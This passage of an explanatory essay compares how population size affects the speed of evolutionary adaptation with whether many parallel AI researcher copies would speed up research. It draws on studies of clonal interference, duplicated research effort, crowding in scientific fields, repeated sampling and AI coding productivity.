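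Among closely related species, those with more genetic diversity had higher adaptive rates. This was statistically clear when Rousselle and colleagues counted only mutations unaffected by a bias in DNA repair toward certain bases (*p* = 0.003), but weaker when they counted all mutations (*p* = 0.08). The relationship was strong in groups with little diversity, such as primates, rodents and ants, and almost flat in flies, mussels and butterflies. This is roughly the pattern to expect if small populations have to wait for useful mutations and large ones don't.

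However, the more diverse of the ten groups didn't adapt faster. Primates and ants even had higher adaptive rates than mussels and fruit flies. Rousselle and colleagues suggest that species with small populations accumulate slightly harmful mutations and so have more to repair. The virus experiment by Silander and colleagues supports this, because useful mutations became more common as fitness fell. If this explanation is right, a larger population finds a given improvement sooner but has fewer improvements left to find.

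According to Rousselle and colleagues, an earlier comparison of 44 pairs of animal species also found no effect of diversity on the adaptive rate (Galtier 2016, *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis*). Neither comparison is conclusive. The newer one has only four to six species in each of its ten groups, and *Changing Population Size in McDonald–Kreitman Style Analyses* reports that estimates of this kind are biased if a species' population size has changed since it separated from its relatives.

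### Faster but not always higher

A population that adapts quickly at first may still end up less fit than one that starts more slowly. In *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, Handel and Rozen (2009) simulated bacterial populations that started with 100, 10,000 or a million cells. They used 50 rugged fitness landscapes, in which every mutation changes the effects of all later ones, and ran each population size 100 times on each landscape.

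The largest populations gained fitness fastest, but the medium ones ended up fitter than the largest in about 22% of the comparisons, and in 54% on one of the landscapes. In a population of a million, nearly every available mutation occurs and the best one usually spreads, even if it leads to a low peak. In a population of 10,000, the best mutation is less likely to occur, and the one that spreads instead sometimes leads to a higher peak. The smallest populations almost never beat the largest, because most of them were still far from any peak when the simulation ended. On much smoother landscapes, the medium populations lost their advantage.

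*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) reviews similar results, including a finding by Servajean and Bitbol that the first peak a population reaches is often highest for populations of intermediate size. But very large populations have another way off a low peak, because with so many individuals, one that already has a harmful mutation may get a second mutation that more than makes up for it. The risk of getting stuck therefore doesn't have to keep growing with population size.

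## Whether more minds working in parallel think faster

A laboratory that has trained one AI researcher can run thousands of copies of it, so a group of AI researchers could grow much faster than any group of people. Whether the larger group would also reach conclusions faster is similar to the question of whether larger populations evolve faster. The parts correspond roughly like this:

| In a population | Among thinkers | What thinkers can do differently |
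|---|---|---|
| An individual | A researcher or a copy of an AI system | Pass on what it has learned |
| A mutation | A new idea | Choose which ideas to try |
| The spread of a useful mutation | Other people or copies adopting the idea | Copy it immediately |
| Clonal interference | Duplicated or discarded work | Agree in advance to divide the work |
| Recombination | Sharing and merging results | Merge many results at once and check that they fit together |

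In large populations that don't mix their genes, clonal interference eliminates most useful mutations, so the speed of adaptation grows only logarithmically with population size. Thinkers can avoid this slowdown because they can combine their discoveries. If an AI agent finds a faster way to run a program, every other agent can have it within seconds without giving up unrelated improvements that others have found.

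Sharing results still takes time. Suppose 1,000 agents each produce one result per day, and reading a result takes a minute. An agent that read everything would spend almost 17 hours a day reading. With 10,000 agents, each day's results would take almost a week to read. A large group therefore has to choose what to read, and it can miss a good idea because nobody read it.

### What animals can't pass on

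Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, because it passes on only its genes. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this makes evolution a bad guide to how fast AI will progress. He assumes a brain makes at least two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genome only once. If an update stores as much information as one round of selection, and people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

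This would explain how humans progressed so quickly without much change to their brains. Pope thinks AI developers shouldn't expect a similar jump, because they don't have the same inefficiency to remove. They already put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of spreading it over a vast number of small learners and then deleting them. He still thinks AI progress could become very fast for other reasons, for example if AI systems did AI research.

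The figure of 100,000 is uncertain because nobody knows how many bits an update adds. In MacKay's model of a species that mixes its genes, selection can gain several thousand bits per generation. If selection gained 4,000 bits per generation and each update that culture preserved added one bit, culture would be only about 30 times as fast as selection. That would still be a large speed-up, so Pope's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

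AI agents can also lose what they learn. If an agent works out why a program keeps crashing but shuts down without leaving a note, the other agents don't learn the cause.

### When researchers do the same work twice

Two researchers can solve the same problem without knowing about each other. Economists usually allow for this with an exponent, λ (lambda):

research output per year = constant × (number of researchers)<sup>λ</sup>

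If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.75, they produce 68% more, and if it is 0.5, they produce 41% more. At 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its output.

Such an exponent could come from researchers duplicating each other's work. Suppose there are 100 promising experiments, and 100 researchers each pick one at random. On average, they run 63 different experiments. With 200 researchers, the average rises to 87, a gain of 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Ten researchers would rarely pick the same experiment, so doubling them to 20 would raise the average by about 90%, for a λ of 0.93.

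So λ varies with how crowded the field is and how well people coordinate. With a shared list, the first 100 researchers could run all 100 experiments. AI copies could keep such a list more easily than competing universities can. Some repetition is still useful, though, because it catches mistakes.

Even with a low exponent, adding researchers increases output much more than adding bacteria to a large population speeds up its adaptation. With a λ of 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would produce about 32 times as much, whereas the population in Desai and Fisher's model adapted only 2.2 times as fast when it grew from a million to a billion.

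### Large fields of science

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked for signs of crowding in 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. They expected new ideas to have more trouble in large fields, partly because readers who can't keep up judge each new paper by its relation to famous ones.

They also expected new ideas to hinder one another, and compared a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with one another and none gets far. This closely parallels clonal interference, with attention taking the place of room in the population.

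The results fit both expectations. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year (a correlation of 0.25), and much less when it publishes 100,000 (0.74). When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if more later papers cite it alone than cite it together with the work it built on, and as highly disruptive if it scores in the top 5% on this measure. The table gives their estimates. The last column is the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

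| Papers per year | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields have a much smaller share of highly disruptive papers, but more of them in total. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.42. This is only a rough guide, since papers aren't researchers and the estimates combine very different subjects. But it suggests that large fields progress less per paper than small ones, not that they progress more slowly overall.

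The cause is also uncertain. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether researchers in a new field explore until they find a productive set of ideas, which then makes the field grow. A field's age would then explain both its size and its stable list of famous papers. They find an effect of size beyond the effect of time, but they can't rule this explanation out. They also acknowledge that progress may now happen in specialities smaller than the fields they measured.

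Citations also measure attention, and a scientist may cite a famous paper out of habit while using a newer idea. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls the hypothesis very plausible, except for advances that a small laboratory can easily check. Its examples are deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, which both spread quickly through very large fields. This exception matters for AI agents because a computer can often check whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

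### Ideas that get harder to find

Even when researchers coordinate well, research can also slow down because the easy discoveries have already been made. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of various technologies by the effective number of researchers working on them. They found this measure of research productivity was falling sharply almost everywhere they looked. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

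Part of that increase could come from duplicated work, which is more common in a larger workforce. Better coordination would reduce the duplication immediately, but a discovery that needs ten years of work would still need it.

The economics site Equitable Growth questions in *Should-Read* why a constant percentage should be the benchmark. If chip density doubled every two years for 44 years, it would be about four million times as high, and so would the amount added each year. With 18 times as many researchers, each one would be adding over 200,000 times as much density as before. Whether research became less productive therefore depends on whether we measure percentage growth or the number of transistors added.

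Harder ideas don't have to stop progress if the number of researchers keeps growing. An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is growth of 6 to 7% a year. A company that could double its number of AI researchers every year would easily exceed that for as long as it had enough chips to run them.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use extra copies is to give them all the same problem, which AI researchers call repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

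1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, all the attempts fail with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

If an attempt takes an hour, a single copy needs 100 hours on average to solve the problem. A hundred copies that start together, and try again each hour if they all fail, need about an hour and 35 minutes on average. That is 63 times faster, although they use 158 hours of computing instead of 100. A thousand copies need almost exactly one hour and use 1,000 hours of computing. Adding more copies can't reduce the time below an hour, because one copy still has to finish an attempt.

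The formula overestimates the benefit of more attempts when they tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half, perhaps because it has learned a concept incorrectly. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts solve only 43% of the problems, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. In the extreme case, the model always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest, so further attempts add nothing.

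Copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots because they learned from the same data and have the same parameters. Random variation in their answers helps only if it sometimes leads them to a different approach. A group of different models, or of people with different training, may do better than a larger group of identical copies.

GPT-5's repeated runs on FrontierMath in 2025 and Astra's attempts at the Erdős conjectures in 2026 both suggest that the chance of success varies a lot between problems. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts but failed every attempt at 56 others, for an overall success rate of about 3%. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, that six-for-six result would have been almost impossible. Astra made only about three attempts at each of the other 56, so it might still solve some of them with more attempts.

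A group also has to recognize the right answer when one of its members finds it. For the Erdős conjectures, a computer could check every proof. Without such a check, the group might vote, but an answer that only one copy in 100 finds will nearly always lose to a common mistake.

### From more activity to more output

Most work isn't a single problem that one lucky attempt can solve. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers who started using AI tools, including programs that suggest the next few words of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. It compared each developer's activity after adopting a tool with that of a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

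The table shows the estimated effect of using all three kinds of tool.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers recorded 180% more commits but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

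If code and human review have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × review<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26% if the amount of review stays the same. The slow stage limits what more workers elsewhere can achieve, as the serial part of a job does in Amdahl's law.

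Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of the code directly, and an AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In four large app marketplaces, they found that the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. The new apps may have been worse, or people may need time to find them. The data doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

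Anthropic's figures also show a gap between activity and progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

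If those agents were as good as Anthropic's researchers, they should increase output dramatically. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that added 30,000 agents of equal ability would see its output rise more than fivefold, even with a λ of 0.5. In July, however, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. That assessment came a month before the count of agents, but it suggests that an agent contributes much less than a researcher, or that something else limits progress, such as computing power for experiments.

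Researchers disagree about how much less. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

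Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up the whole field by the same factor. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Greenblatt disagrees in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thinks researchers who worked 40 times faster would much more than double progress, and guesses that working five times faster would be enough to double it. Having five times as many researchers would probably help less than making each one five times faster, because people in the larger group would duplicate some work and have to wait for one another.

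### What a hundred copies can do

A hundred copies of an AI system can summarize 100 separate documents about 100 times as fast as one copy. They can find a proof 63 times as fast if each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a computer checks the results. If every step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, they are no faster than a single copy. More minds can therefore reach more conclusions per second if the work can be divided, the attempts differ, and the group can check and use what its members find.

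Adding minds in parallel doesn't automatically raise the number of conclusions per operation, since a group of identical copies often uses more computing than one copy would. Cooperation can sometimes raise it, because if one agent finds a better method and shares it, all of them may need fewer operations from then on. That gain comes from the method rather than the number of minds.

A hundred copies also can't get more evidence from the same blood test than one copy can, and some observations take a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic accepts that even an AI that designs its own successors couldn't quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. More copies could follow more patients, but they would still have to wait decades for the results.
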